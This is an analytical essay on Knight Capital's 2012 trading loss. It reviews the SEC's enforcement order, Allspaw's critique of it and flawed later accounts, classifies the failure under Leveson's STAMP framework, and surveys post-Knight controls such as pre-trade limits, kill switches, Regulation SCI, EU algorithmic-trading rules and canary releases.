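SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the securities industry's trade association, reports a consensus among the industry panelists for internal quality assurance teams and peer review. The panelists thought outside reviewers would take too long to learn the business. Everyone on the afternoon panel supported kill switches, but they could not agree on how to build them. Schapiro asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool might be best. The panelists wanted several layers of thresholds, and time for discussion before a switch was activated. These precautions would reduce the risk of cutting off a healthy firm, but Knight was losing about $10 million a minute on average, so a ten-minute discussion would have cost it around $100 million.

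### The order and the penalty

The SEC published its case against Knight on 16 October 2013. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, about 2.6 percent of the trading loss, and accepted a censure. In its press release, the SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

The rule sets specific requirements for capital limits and for erroneous orders, and the latter expressly cover duplicates and orders that are too large in total over a short period. The SEC found that Knight had violated both requirements, because no firm-wide limit could block an order and nothing adequately checked the orders SMARS was about to send to the market.

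The SEC also faulted Knight's written description of its controls, its reviews of them, and a certificate that the chief executive signed in March 2012. The rule requires the chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply, but Knight's certificate stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC counted the certificate as a violation, although it accepted that the wording was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed, and that the eight senior employees who signed a supporting report with a similar error believed Knight was complying.

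The SEC judged the failures in deploying software under a more general duty to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. It concluded that this duty required Knight to have procedures for installing new code, keeping unused code from running, and telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system.

The SEC says that a simple double-check could have averted the events of 1 August. In the same paragraph, it names two other missed chances, the 97 emails and a retest of Power Peg in 2005, and adds that all these shortcomings mattered more because SMARS lacked sufficient controls of its own. Read without that context, the remark about the double-check makes the loss look like a clerical slip.

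Daniel Hawke, the head of the SEC's market abuse unit, advised brokers in the press release to ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what safety nets would limit the harm. Leveson would probably find the first question too narrow, since an accident can happen without any component malfunctioning. The second question is broader, because a limit on the firm's total position works whatever caused the bad orders.

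Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, order routers, capital limits and incident response. It could not dismiss the consultant without the SEC staff's consent. Knight could propose an alternative to any recommendation it disliked, but had to follow the original if the consultant rejected the alternative.

The SEC called the violations willful. It explained in a footnote to its order that in securities law the word means only that a firm knew what it was doing, whether or not it knew that it was breaking a rule.

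### Allspaw's objection

Software engineers and journalists soon began to use the order to explain the accident. On 25 October 2013, SiliconANGLE (2013) concluded from the SEC's filing that the cause was a badly executed deployment. *Knightmare* (2014), an engineer's retelling of a kind that is widely shared, is subtitled "A DevOps Cautionary Tale" (DevOps is the practice of combining software development with running live systems).

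Allspaw wrote his Kitchen Soap post to argue against this use of the order. He agrees that the SEC did its job, which was to compare Knight's conduct with the rules. But engineers read accident reports to learn how the accident happened and how to prevent the next one, and he thinks a list of broken rules explains neither.

Much of the order describes what Knight lacked: a second technician, a written protocol and an adequate review. Allspaw calls such statements counterfactuals, because they describe a world in which the accident did not happen. He argues that they cannot explain what did happen, since people do what makes sense to them given their goals and what they can see at the time. The technician who left out the eighth server presumably believed that all eight had been updated. Saying that somebody should have checked does not explain that belief, or why nobody at Knight thought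 a check was necessary.

Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge earlier decisions. Allspaw asks whether readers would think Knight more prudent if it had lost only $1,000 with the same controls. He has a similar complaint about the words "appropriate" and "reasonably designed". If the accident is what shows that the controls were inadequate, then they were adequate on 31 July. He points out that engineers generally believe their systems are reasonably designed, or they would still be working on them. He would rather know where Knight's confidence in its systems came from.

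Allspaw is most persuasive about the rollback. The SEC reports that removing the new code made matters worse, and he asks whether it is surprising that engineers who saw trouble just after a release went back to the last version known to work. The order does not include which signals led the team to roll back, whether they discussed it, or whether one person acted alone. Without those details, a reader could easily conclude that Knight should not have rolled back. That would be a poor general rule, because rolling back is right in many incidents.

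The section on capital limits has some of the order's best evidence about what Knight's senior staff could see that morning, but Allspaw passes over it, remarking that nothing in it has much value for explanation or prevention. The section describes a risk monitor that showed positions without their limits and fell behind in heavy trading, and an account that mixed positions from several sources. These problems help explain why the staff did not trace the enormous position straight to its cause.

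### Two replies

Richard Cook, a safety researcher whom Allspaw quotes in the post, replied in the comments that Allspaw had not gone far enough. Laboratory studies show that people who know an outcome judge earlier decisions in its light, even when warned about the bias. Cook concludes that an objective account is a fantasy and that a different investigator would have produced a differently biased one. He compares accidents to Rorschach inkblots, in which people see what they bring to them. Investigators also tend to leave out causes that nobody could change, such as gravity in an air crash.

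Allspaw accepted most of this. It weakens his contrast between the SEC's order and a proper investigation, but some accounts can still be better than others. For example, an investigator who interviewed the technician would know whether a screen had shown eight successful installations, and hindsight would not change the answer.

A commenter who signed as JC, and who evidently knew order routers well, thought the talk of hindsight missed the point. The SEC had required risk controls at the gateway to the market years before the accident, so the standard did not depend on hindsight. JC described an order router as a closed loop whose feedback travels through the market and back, with unpredictable delays and dropped connections. Such a device needs an independent gateway that can limit the damage, as well as good software practice.

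Allspaw answered that the rule was far from exact, because it requires "appropriate" thresholds and ten trading firms would give ten different answers about what is appropriate. He also repeated that discussing rules does not explain why Knight ended up in that position.

JC has the better case on capital limits. Firms could disagree about the right threshold, but Knight had a gross position of $6.65 billion and about $1.5 billion of equity, so even a limit of four times its equity would have stopped the orders before the end. For the 33 Account, Knight had already judged a $2 million limit appropriate.

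Allspaw's criticism is stronger against the findings on deployment. A firm can tell little in advance from the phrase "reasonably designed" about whether it needs a second technician or a protocol for retired code, and it is easy to read those requirements into the phrase after an accident.

### What the public record leaves out

The SEC issued the order after accepting a settlement offer from Knight, which consented to the findings without admitting or denying them. No court tested the evidence, but the technical facts are probably sound, since the SEC had investigated and Knight had agreed to their publication. However, both sides needed only enough detail to support the findings of violations.

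Nobody is known to have carried out an independent investigation of the accident. When a US airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, makes and enforces the rules. Allspaw notes that electronic trading had no such investigator, only the SEC. Knight hired a consultant to assess whether it now complied with the rule, rather than to investigate the accident. The order required the consultant to send reports to Knight and the SEC's staff, but did not require anyone to publish them.

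Johan Bergström, another commenter on Allspaw's post, observed that when one kind of account is missing, people use whatever account they have in its place. Later writers have also added details. Borrill (2026), in *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*, writes that Knight's deployment script "failed silently when SSH connections dropped", leaving one of the eight servers with the old code. (SSH is a standard way to log in to a remote computer.) He cites the SEC's press release, but it mentions no script or dropped connection, only that Knight "incorrectly deployed" the new code. According to the order, a technician did not copy the code to one server.

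The claim about a script may come from *The Knight Capital Disaster*, which gives a much more detailed account. In this account, Knight's official process was for a person to log in to each SMARS machine and copy the program by hand. The operations team saw that somebody could easily miss a machine, so they wrote a script to go through all of them. The account is plausible, but it is weak evidence because it is partly second- or third-hand. It is also compatible with the order, because a technician who ran a faulty script would still have failed to copy the code.

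The two explanations imply different remedies. If the technician forgot a server, a script that worked through a list of servers would have been a good remedy. If a script skipped the server and reported success, the script itself caused the error, and Knight needed a separate check of what each server was running. A script failure would also answer Allspaw's question about why the technician was confident. That may be part of the explanation's appeal, but it does not make it better supported.

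### The 98 percent estimate

A different kind of overreach appears in Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. They use Knight to illustrate a formula for the expected loss from an automated system:

Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm when the system has automation level A, which ranges from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average size of the loss when harm occurs. Separating these terms is useful because a firm can work on making failures rarer or on stopping them from spreading. The capital limit that Knight lacked is a measure of the second kind.

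For Knight, they put the loss at $440 million, the automation level at 0.9 and the maximum exposure at an estimated $500 million. They then solve 440 = P(F) × 0.9 × 500 and get a failure probability of about 98 percent for each deployment.

An expected loss is an average over all deployments, including the ones where nothing went wrong, so the main mistake is to treat the loss on one day as an expected loss. If Knight had made 200 deployments and lost money on only this one, the average loss would be $2.2 million, and the same equation would give a failure probability of about half a percent. The number 200 is invented, but the calculation needs a deployment count, and Knight's is not public. Srivastava and Sah themselves write, in their plans for future research, that turning incidents into rates requires knowing how many deployments they came from.

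The other inputs are also shaky. The $500 million is the authors' own estimate of the most Knight could have lost, while the formula calls for an average. The 0.9 is a level of automation, which they insert where the formula needs a probability. Even as a level it is odd, since on their scale a system that makes its own decisions scores 1, and they describe Knight's order execution as fully autonomous. Small changes to these inputs produce very different answers, some of them impossible:

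| Change to the calculation | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| Loss of $460 million, the SEC's figure | 102% |
| Probability of harm of 0.85, which the authors use for the same automation level in a lending example | 104% |
| Probability of harm of 1, matching full automation | 88% |
| Maximum exposure of $1 billion | 49% |
| Average loss over 200 deployments | 0.5% |

The 98 percent is also hard to believe. Combined with the 0.9, it implies that about 88 percent of deployments end in serious harm. If deployments were independent, the chance of ten in a row without such harm would be about one in two billion. A firm that handled a tenth of US share trading could not have stayed in business for long at that rate.

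Srivastava and Sah also estimate that stronger oversight, including a five-minute kill switch, would have cut the expected loss by 83 percent, and that better testing would have cut it by 90 percent. The first estimate depends on the 98 percent figure and on an assumed 15 percent chance that a failure would still cause harm. For the second, they assume that testing would reduce the failure probability to 10 percent. A kill switch might well have saved Knight most of its money, but how fast the position grew is better evidence of that than their estimate. To estimate how often such deployments fail, a researcher would need Knight's deployment records, including the mistakes that staff caught in time.

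## Which STAMP category fits

The SEC's findings establish most of what happened at Knight, but not which STAMP category fits. The eighth server may have carried out a sound command badly, which is an execution flaw in STAMP, or some controller may have given a command that was unsafe in the circumstances. An engineer would look for the cause of an execution flaw in the path between the command and its effect, and for the cause of an unsafe command in the controller's rules and information.

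There appears to be no published analysis of the Knight loss using STAMP or CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP), the procedure for applying the model to accidents. The closest study is Vecellio's *High Frequency Trading, Accident Investigation, and the 6 May 2010 Stock Market*, which applies STAMP to the flash crash. Its findings do not carry over directly because the flash crash was a market-wide collapse in prices, while Knight's loss came from a fault inside one firm. The classification below is therefore new, and it rests mainly on the SEC's order, which Allspaw warned on Kitchen Soap cannot serve as a post-mortem.

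### How the categories developed

Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), sorted the flaws in a control loop into three groups:

- **Inadequate enforcement of constraints.** The controller's commands are missing, ineffective or inappropriate. Perhaps nobody identified the hazard, the controller's rules (its control algorithm) are flawed, its process model is wrong, or several controllers do not coordinate.
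- **Inadequate execution of the control action.** The command is sound but goes wrong afterwards, through a communication flaw, inadequate operation of the actuator or a time lag.
- **Inadequate or missing feedback.** The design leaves out information that the controller needs, or the information arrives late, wrong or not at all.

The article's section on execution is only two sentences long, and it equates a problem in the actuator with a "fault or failure".

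In her 2011 book, Leveson kept the distinction between commands and their execution but rearranged the rest. She moved feedback problems under the controller, because bad information produces a bad process model, and made coordination a separate group. The execution case became "Appropriate control actions were provided but not followed," for which she gives four possible reasons. The command may not get through, the actuator or the controlled process may have a fault, the process may lack something it needs, such as power, or an outside disturbance may interfere.

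The STPA handbook by Leveson and Thomas applies the distinction by having the analyst ask both why a controller would give an unsafe command and why a command would be executed improperly or not at all. An unsafe control action is one that, in a particular context and worst-case surroundings, will lead to a hazard, which is a system state that can end in a loss. There are four types: the controller fails to give a command, gives one that it should not, gives one at the wrong time, or applies one for too long or too short a time. The handbook's list of execution problems is longer than the 2004 list and includes changes to the actuator over time and "incorrect configuration".

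Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, divides each of the handbook's two questions again, which gives four classes of scenario. He regards them as a more formal arrangement of what the handbook already contained. An earlier version of the slides, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), has the same classes but calls the faulty element "inadequate" instead of "unsafe". Some part of the Knight case fits every one of them:

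| Class | Meaning | Possible match at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe controller behaviour | The controller receives correct information about the situation and still gives the unsafe command | The eighth server sent more child orders although Knight had received reports of the executions |
| Unsafe feedback | The situation is real, but the controller's information does not show it | The programs that sent orders had no known way to detect that one server held old code |
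| Unsafe control path | The controller does not give a command, but the controlled process receives it anyway | No customer ordered the surplus shares, but the market received orders for them |
| Unsafe process behaviour | The controlled process receives a command and does not respond properly, or acts without one | The eighth server received a retail order and did not handle it as one |

### The case for an execution flaw

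On 1 August, setting the flag to "yes" meant that an order should go through the Retail Liquidity Program. The customers wanted the shares, and the program was open. Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg.

This is close to a controlled experiment, because the same command produced a different result when only the machine differed. The machine must therefore account for the difference. If the platform had been setting the flag on the wrong orders, all eight servers should have had the problem.

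Leveson and Thomas describe an actuator that receives a command correctly but responds inadequately, which fits the eighth server very well. Their "incorrect configuration" also fits, since the server still had an old program when the rest of the system relied on a new one. Thomas's unsafe control path fits too if the market is the controlled process and SMARS lies on the path to it. A customer asked for 1,000 shares, and the market received orders for many times that number.

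This reading doesn't require any component to fail. Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy pilot who, following a test plan, aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. The aircraft's software could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile instead. Every component did what its designers intended, but one could naturally say that the pilot gave one command and the aircraft executed another. The same could be said of Knight's flagged orders.

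The execution reading also makes sense of the SEC's complaint that Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. An engineer would want that kind of feedback from any actuator, because without it nobody can tell whether the actuator carried out its commands. On this view, Knight's mistake was to rely on SMARS to execute approved orders without measuring its output.

### The router as a controller

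The eighth server fits the 2018 wording because a working machine can have the wrong configuration. It does not fit the 2004 wording, "fault or failure", because it ran its code exactly as Knight's programmers had left it. An analyst could also treat the problem as a communication flaw, since the flag arrived intact but had different meanings for the sender and the receiver. Communication flaws also belong to the execution group, so the problem would stay in that group.

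A more serious difficulty is that SMARS was an actuator to the rest of Knight's platform but also the controller of its own child orders. Leveson's book briefly states that the flaws of such an actuator are the ones already listed for controllers. "Bad execution" is therefore a provisional diagnosis until the analyst finds out which of the actuator's own commands were unsafe.

Leveson and Thomas write an unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The unsafe control action for the eighth server would be "The SMARS server provides a child order when the parent order is already full, so Knight acquires a position no customer asked for."

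The context in such a statement has to be the actual state of affairs. A controller's mistaken belief is a possible cause of the unsafe command, and the handbook leaves causes to a later step. The earlier test for a careful router (with parent order Q, executed shares E, outstanding shares W and next child order c) makes the difference clear. The router can only use its own count of executed shares, M, so it sends the next child order if

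M + W + c ≤ Q

but that child order is unsafe if

E + W + c > Q

As long as M equals E, the router never sends an unsafe order. On the eighth server, M in effect stayed at zero. Suppose ten child orders of 100 shares have filled a parent order for 1,000, and none are outstanding. For an eleventh child order of 100 shares, the router's sum is 0 + 0 + 100 = 100, which is below the limit of 1,000, but the true sum is 1,000 + 0 + 100 = 1,100. The order therefore passes the router's test even though it is unsafe.

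Two of Leveson's categories could explain why M was wrong. The first is inadequate modification of a control algorithm, which happened when Knight's programmers moved the counting function in 2005. The second is missing feedback, since SMARS did not receive notice that parent orders had been filled. The SEC's order does not make clear whether reports of individual executions reached the eighth server and went uncounted, or never reached Power Peg. Knowing this would help decide whether the failure counts as unsafe controller behaviour or unsafe feedback in Thomas's scheme.

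The defective stopping rule is needed to explain the size of the loss. The execution reading explains why Power Peg ran, but not why running the wrong version for 45 minutes cost more than $460 million.

### Was the flagged order an unsafe command?

The execution reading also assumes that the flagged order was the right command. This is doubtful under the handbook's definition, because one SMARS server actually still held Power Peg on 1 August. "Knight's platform provides a flagged order to a SMARS server that still holds Power Peg" is a well-formed unsafe control action. It should not include the staff's belief that all eight servers had the new code, since that belief explains the command but does not make it safe. The Mars Polar Lander's shutdown command was likewise unsafe because the craft was actually in the air.

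A defender of the execution reading could reply that if every command sent to a defective actuator were unsafe, no execution flaws would be left. Leveson and Thomas clearly do not intend that. In one of their examples, an aircraft's automatic braking system sends a brake command after landing, but the hydraulic pressure is too low for the brakes to work. They treat this as a proper command that the aircraft did not execute.

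They give no explicit rule for separating the two kinds of case, but their definition suggests comparing what happens when the controller gives the command with what happens when it withholds it. Without hydraulic pressure, the aircraft fails to slow down either way, so the brake command does no harm. At Knight, a flagged order that reached the eighth server started the runaway trading, and withholding it would have prevented this, so the command was an unsafe control action.

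By this test, the Navy pilot's command was unsafe too, given where the antenna was. In STPA, that label does not imply blame. The pilot had followed instructions, and apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute a live missile.

The comparison between the seven servers and the eighth now looks less decisive. Nobody disputes that the server made the difference, but this doesn't show that the flagged order was appropriate for all eight servers, because whether a command is safe depends on its context.

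Leveson and Thomas recommend turning each unsafe control action into a constraint on the controller. Here the constraint would be that the platform must not send flagged orders to SMARS while any server that could receive them holds Power Peg. To obey it, the platform or the people in charge of it would have needed to know which version each server was running. The SEC's order describes no such feedback. It also doesn't identify who decided to start sending flagged orders on 1 August, or whether that person could have delayed them.

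### Asynchronous evolution

Under either reading, we have to explain how a server with old code came to receive a flag with a new meaning. The best description is asynchronous evolution. Leveson uses the term in discussing Leplat's work on accidents in the steel industry. Her examples include the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused Ariane 4's inertial reference software but followed a different path. The new path violated an assumption in the software, and the rocket was lost shortly after launch.

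At least three times, Knight changed one part of its system without making the matching change in another. In 2005, programmers moved the counting function without adapting Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight gave the flag a new meaning but left the old code on one server. On 1 August, the rollback returned the other seven servers to the old code while the programs that sent orders kept using the flag's new meaning.

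Leveson's pacemaker example may be closer to Knight than the lost rocket is. Engineers had assumed that patients would be adults, lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began to use pacemakers in children, and the safety analysis no longer held even though nobody had altered the pacemaker. Power Peg's safety also depended on an assumption about its surroundings, namely that no program would set its flag.

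Leveson's remedy is to record such assumptions so that people making later changes can find them. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, Knight had marked the flag as obsolete. That label would discourage developers from using the flag for Power Peg, but a developer looking for a spare flag could also conclude that this one was free. A note that setting the flag could still start code on the live servers would have been more useful.

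In her 2011 book, Leveson discusses asynchronous evolution under control algorithms rather than actuators. Her 2004 classification lists it under both algorithms that have not kept up with a changed process and flaws in updating process models. Neither work lists it under execution, which slightly favours treating Knight's loss as a controller problem. But the definition covers any part of a system, including an actuator that falls behind, and the handbook lists changes over time for both controllers and actuators. Asynchronous evolution therefore explains how the mismatch arose, but it does not show whether the loss came from an execution flaw or an unsafe command.

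### Five control loops

The flagged order and the child orders belong to different control loops, and several other loops contributed to the loss. The table below separates five of them. For software, "belief" means only the process model that its behaviour implied. The beliefs of Knight's staff are partly inferred from their actions.

| Loop | Command | Belief | Feedback | Flaw | Repair the label suggests |
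|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order handling, controlling SMARS | Handle this order under the Retail Liquidity Program | Every server has the new code | None known about the servers' versions | Execution flaw if the command was right; unsafe command if the actual state counts | Confirm every server's version before sending flagged orders, or use a new flag |
| Eighth server, controlling child orders | Buy or sell another batch of shares | The parent order is not yet full | Executions not counted; news of filled orders not passed on | Unsafe command from a defective stopping rule | Repair or delete Power Peg; compare child orders with the parent order independently |
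| Deployment staff, controlling the servers' code | Install the new code on all eight servers | The installation is complete | No second review | Command omitted or not executed on one server | Read back the version from each server |
| Incident responders, controlling SMARS during the loss | Remove the new code from seven servers | The new code is the likely cause, and the old version is safe | Unread emails; late and partly wrong position data | Unsafe command to roll back; command to disconnect missing or late | Give staff a clear rule for disconnecting SMARS; check that the old version is safe with current orders |
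| Knight's management and the SEC, controlling market access | Keep erroneous orders and excessive positions out of the market | Existing controls satisfy the rule | Reviews that mostly confirmed existing controls | Rule not carried out, or a mistaken view of the controls | Link capital limits to an automatic stop; review what happens if the router misbehaves |

In the deployment loop, the category depends on whether the technician forgot the eighth server or a script skipped it, and the public record doesn't establish which happened. Forgetting the server would be an unsafe control action of the "not provided" type, whereas a script skipping it would be a failure to execute a proper command.

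Better feedback would have helped in either case, provided it showed the system's actual state. Leveson describes accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which operators commanded a valve to move and received a signal that it had moved. The signal showed only that power had reached the valve. A message that a script has finished copying files could mislead in the same way.

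The incident responders' loop contains the clearest unsafe command in the case. Knight's staff decided to remove the new code and did so on all seven servers with no error in execution, but the removal made matters worse. The responders also made an error of omission by leaving SMARS connected to the market while they looked for the fault.

The rollback resembles another of Leveson's examples, the loss of contact with the SOHO spacecraft in 1998. That happened partly because nobody had told the operators about a functional change in a procedure for slowing down the spacecraft's gyroscopes. Knight's responders may also not have known that the flag's new meaning had made the old version of SMARS dangerous. This could explain the rollback, but the SEC does not report what they knew.

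The top loop's category depends on whether it is viewed from the SEC's position or Knight's. For the SEC, the market access rule was a sound command that Knight did not carry out. Knight's staff had compared their controls with the rule and concluded that they complied, so from inside the firm the flaw was in their understanding of its systems. Allspaw's complaint that the rule was vaguely worded would add a third possibility, that the command itself was inadequate, though this hardly applies to the capital limit.

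### Where the loop is drawn

The change of label at the top is part of a general pattern. When a subordinate controller gives an unsafe command, the same event is classified one level up as a sound instruction badly executed. An analyst can therefore reclassify an execution flaw as an unsafe command by moving down a level, and can repeat this until the actuator is something like a relay or a cable, which issues no commands.

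Moving down in this way at Knight finds no broken part. So far as the public record shows, the network delivered the flags, the eighth server ran the code it had, and the exchanges executed the orders they received. The main possible exception would be a script that failed during deployment.

"Execution flaw" is a fair label for the loop in which Knight's platform passed orders to SMARS, its router, particularly for someone responsible for that platform. It is not the best label for the whole accident because it doesn't cover what happened inside the router. The surplus trading came from unsafe commands. The eighth server sent child orders for parent orders that were already full because it no longer counted executions. The flagged order that started this was also unsafe given the actual state of the system. Asynchronous evolution best explains how the system got into that state.

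How much the label matters depends on what the analyst does next. Leveson and Thomas reassure beginners that a mistake about who controls whom usually has little effect on the results of STPA. For instance, an analyst who wrongly classes a command as feedback will miss it when looking for unsafe commands, but should find the same scenario later when looking for feedback problems.

The same should be true of a full analysis of Knight. An analyst who started with the flagged order would find the server with the wrong configuration and then the broken count inside it. Someone who started with the child orders would find the broken count first and then ask why the server was running Power Peg. A firm that stopped at the first label, such as "failed deployment", might check its servers' versions carefully and still have a router that could send orders without limit.

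### Classification without a root cause

Leveson would not accept any of these labels as the root cause. In the 2011 book, Leveson writes that there is no root cause in STAMP, and that the "cause" of an accident is a control structure that, in some circumstances, allows a breach of a safety constraint. In the 2004 article, Leveson criticizes the usual search for a root cause, in which investigators work backwards through a chain of events and stop at a point chosen for practical reasons. If they want to assign blame, they tend to stop at the first person or thing that seems suitable.

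An analysis of the Knight loss could stop tracing causes at the technician, the missing second review, the decision to reuse the flag, the untested change of 2005 or the decision to keep Power Peg on the servers in 2003. Varma's choice of the 2005 change is a judgement about which repair would have helped most. A capital limit that could block orders would also have contained the damage.

Even when everyone agrees on the events, the links between them are open to interpretation. Leveson's example is an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot typed "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo, but the computer used that letter for a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. She lists seven explanations for the mistaken entry, including a lapse in crew procedure, poor training, the design of the computer and the lack of an international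 standard. Each could explain the entry by itself, but an investigator who chose only one would miss fixes for the other problems.

Leveson also quotes the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who argued that if one "root cause" were prevented, another would often trigger the accident later. Knight's history partly supports this. Its October 2011 loss involved a different system and a different mistake, but again Knight had no general means of stopping erroneous orders. Further losses of some kind were therefore likely, but it is much harder to show that a loss of $460 million was likely. Power Peg had sat on the servers for nine years without doing harm, and it became so destructive only because of a reused flag, a missed server and a broken count. If Knight had updated the eighth server, it might never have had a loss that large.

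Even if classification cannot identify the root cause, it can help an investigator find causes that a simple story would leave out. Leveson describes the 1994 accident in which US fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. The investigation identified 130 factors, but only one officer was court-martialed, and that officer was acquitted. She observes that learning more about an accident makes it harder to hold one person responsible and easier to find ways to prevent the next accident.

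The categories raise three questions about Knight that someone with access to its records could answer. Could anyone have held back the flagged orders until all eight servers were ready? Did reports of executions reach the eighth server? Did the people who ordered the rollback know that the flag had once been used for Power Peg? The SEC didn't need to answer any of these to establish that Knight had broken the market access rule.

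## Rollout controls in trading and software after Knight

A broker can guard against an accident like Knight's by limiting what its router can send to the market, whatever code the router is running. It can also change its software in a way that keeps old and new code from combining dangerously. Financial regulators have worked on both since 2012, but most of the methods for changing software come from large internet companies, whose recent outages are a good test of them.

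### Limits and kill switches

Under a pre-trade limit, a program checks each order just before it goes to the exchange. The program keeps its own total of the firm's position and outstanding orders, and blocks any order that would take the total past the limit. At Knight, such a check would have contained the surplus child orders but would not have revealed the missed server or the broken count.

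The market access rule already required capital limits that could block orders, so the US needed firms to apply those limits more than it needed a new rule. When the Chicago Fed interviewed the industry in 2012, most of the trading firms that built their own systems said they ran fewer checks on some strategies, because each check delays an order. Some brokers relied entirely on the exchanges' checks. One exchange said it could spot a runaway program that moved prices sharply, but not one that built up a position slowly.

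Limits also depend on fresh data. Some exchanges reported completed trades to firms almost instantly, while others took hours or waited until the end of the day. A limit that relied on hourly reports would have been useless against Knight's loss, which took 45 minutes.

A person or a preset threshold can trigger a kill switch. At the SEC's October 2012 roundtable, Lou Pastina, the New York Stock Exchange's head of operations, suggested that an exchange could halt a broker whose trading volume exceeded a preset level, according to Markets Media's *SEC Addresses Market Technology After Knight Debacle* (2012).

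A rough calculation suggests that a threshold of five times Knight's normal trading rate would have stopped the firm within about three minutes on 1 August, with a loss of perhaps $30 million. Knight handled about ten percent of US share trading. If its usual share at the exchange was similar and it caused all the extra volume that morning, the 12 percent rise in total volume in the first minute means that it was trading at more than twice its normal rate. By the third minute, when total volume was 116 percent above normal, it was trading at more than 12 times its normal rate.

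The New York Stock Exchange's Rule 7.19 now lets member firms set credit limits on the exchange's systems and choose whether a breach blocks their orders, but it does not require them to use these tools. An exchange sees only its own part of a firm's trading, so a firm that trades on many venues still needs its own limit.

### Regulation SCI

The SEC adopted Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) in November 2014. Organisations covered by the rule must have written policies for developing and testing their systems, report serious malfunctions to the SEC and review their systems every year. These duties are more relevant to Knight's deployment and slow response than to its missing capital limit.

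But the rule would not have covered Knight's router. It applies to exchanges, clearing agencies, the larger alternative trading systems (private venues that match buyers and sellers) and a few other bodies the market depends on. It does not cover a firm just because it is a large broker or market maker. If a broker also runs a large alternative trading system, the rule covers that venue but generally not the rest of the firm.

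In April 2023 the SEC proposed extending the rule to more of the market's key participants, according to LexBlog's *SEC formally withdraws various proposed rules* (2025). The proposal would have covered the largest brokers, and one of its tests was whether a firm handled ten percent of the dollar volume in listed shares, so Knight would have been a borderline case.

The SEC withdrew the plan on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others. According to *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* (Swan and Appelman, 2025), the SEC would have to publish a new proposal and invite comments again to revive it. The withdrawal left a firm like Knight under the market access rule but outside Regulation SCI.

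### The EU's rule on trading algorithms

The EU regulates trading firms' software more directly. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that trade by algorithm. EU law exempts a router that only chooses where to send an order, but SMARS also decided how to divide each parent order, so the regulation would probably have covered it.

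Article 5 requires a firm to have a clear method for developing and testing an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it, and a person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment or update. Article 11 requires a review before any material change to the live system. Knight had no written procedure for either.

Before a firm puts an algorithm into use, Article 8, on controlled deployment, requires it to limit the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it sends orders to. These limits would reduce the damage from a faulty new program. Knight's new retail code worked properly, though, and the runaway trading came from code that nobody thought they were deploying. Limits on everything leaving the router would have caught that trading, but limits inside the new program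 would have missed it.

The kill functionality requirement in Article 12 has a similar gap if a firm reads it narrowly. Article 12 requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately at every venue. Power Peg's orders were executing at about 1,500 a second, so cancelling the few still waiting would have done little unless Knight also stopped SMARS from sending more.

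Article 15 fits the accident better. It requires a throttle that counts how often an algorithmic strategy has executed and disables the system after a preset number of executions, until a designated staff member turns it back on. Power Peg averaged about 19,000 executions for each parent order, so almost any sensible limit would have stopped it early.

Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British markets regulator, publishes the UK version as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Its chapter on resilient trading systems is marked as updated on 23 October 2025.

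### Canary releases

A canary release is a staged rollout in which the new version first handles a small share of live traffic, perhaps one percent, while monitoring software compares its errors and delays with those of the old version. The share rises in steps if the two look alike, and the traffic goes back to the old version if the new one looks worse.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, uses this approach for the platform where customers run their own programs. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, an account of its repairs after two outages in late 2025, updates reach non-paying customers first and then spread in waves. Monitoring should catch a bad update and reverse it automatically while it affects only a small percentage of those customers. In one week of 2026, the company began more than 50 of these rollouts.

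The comparison works best for common faults. Suppose a canary handles 10,000 requests and the old version fails on one request in 1,000. About ten failures would be normal, so 50 would be a clear warning. But a new fault that affects only one request in 100,000 has about a ten percent chance of appearing in the canary even once (1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000), so the canary will usually look healthy.

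No retail orders could reach Knight before 1 August, so a useful canary would have had to start that morning, with a few retail orders going to one server, then another. Fewer orders would then have reached Power Peg, but each could still have done a lot of damage. The $460 million loss averages about $2.2 million for each of the 212 parent orders. A canary limits only how many cases a fault can affect, so a firm also needs a separate limit on the harm in each case.

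### Deployment, activation and old flags

A common rollout method separates installing code from activating it. Engineers install the new code on every server, switched off behind a flag. After confirming that all the servers have it, they turn it on for their own accounts, then for a few customers and finally for everyone. If something goes wrong, they can turn the flag off without reinstalling anything.

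Knight activated its retail code all at once, through the programs that set the flag. The safe way to back out was therefore to stop those programs from setting it before changing the code on the servers. That would have kept further retail orders away from Power Peg, but parent orders already running there would have continued until somebody disconnected the server.

A flag also needs an orderly retirement:

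1. Engineers change every program that sets the flag so that it no longer does.
2. They log any message that still carries the flag, and wait until none appear.
3. They delete the code that the flag selects and check that it has gone from every server.
4. They make the receiving programs reject the flag, and reserve it so that nobody can give it a new meaning.

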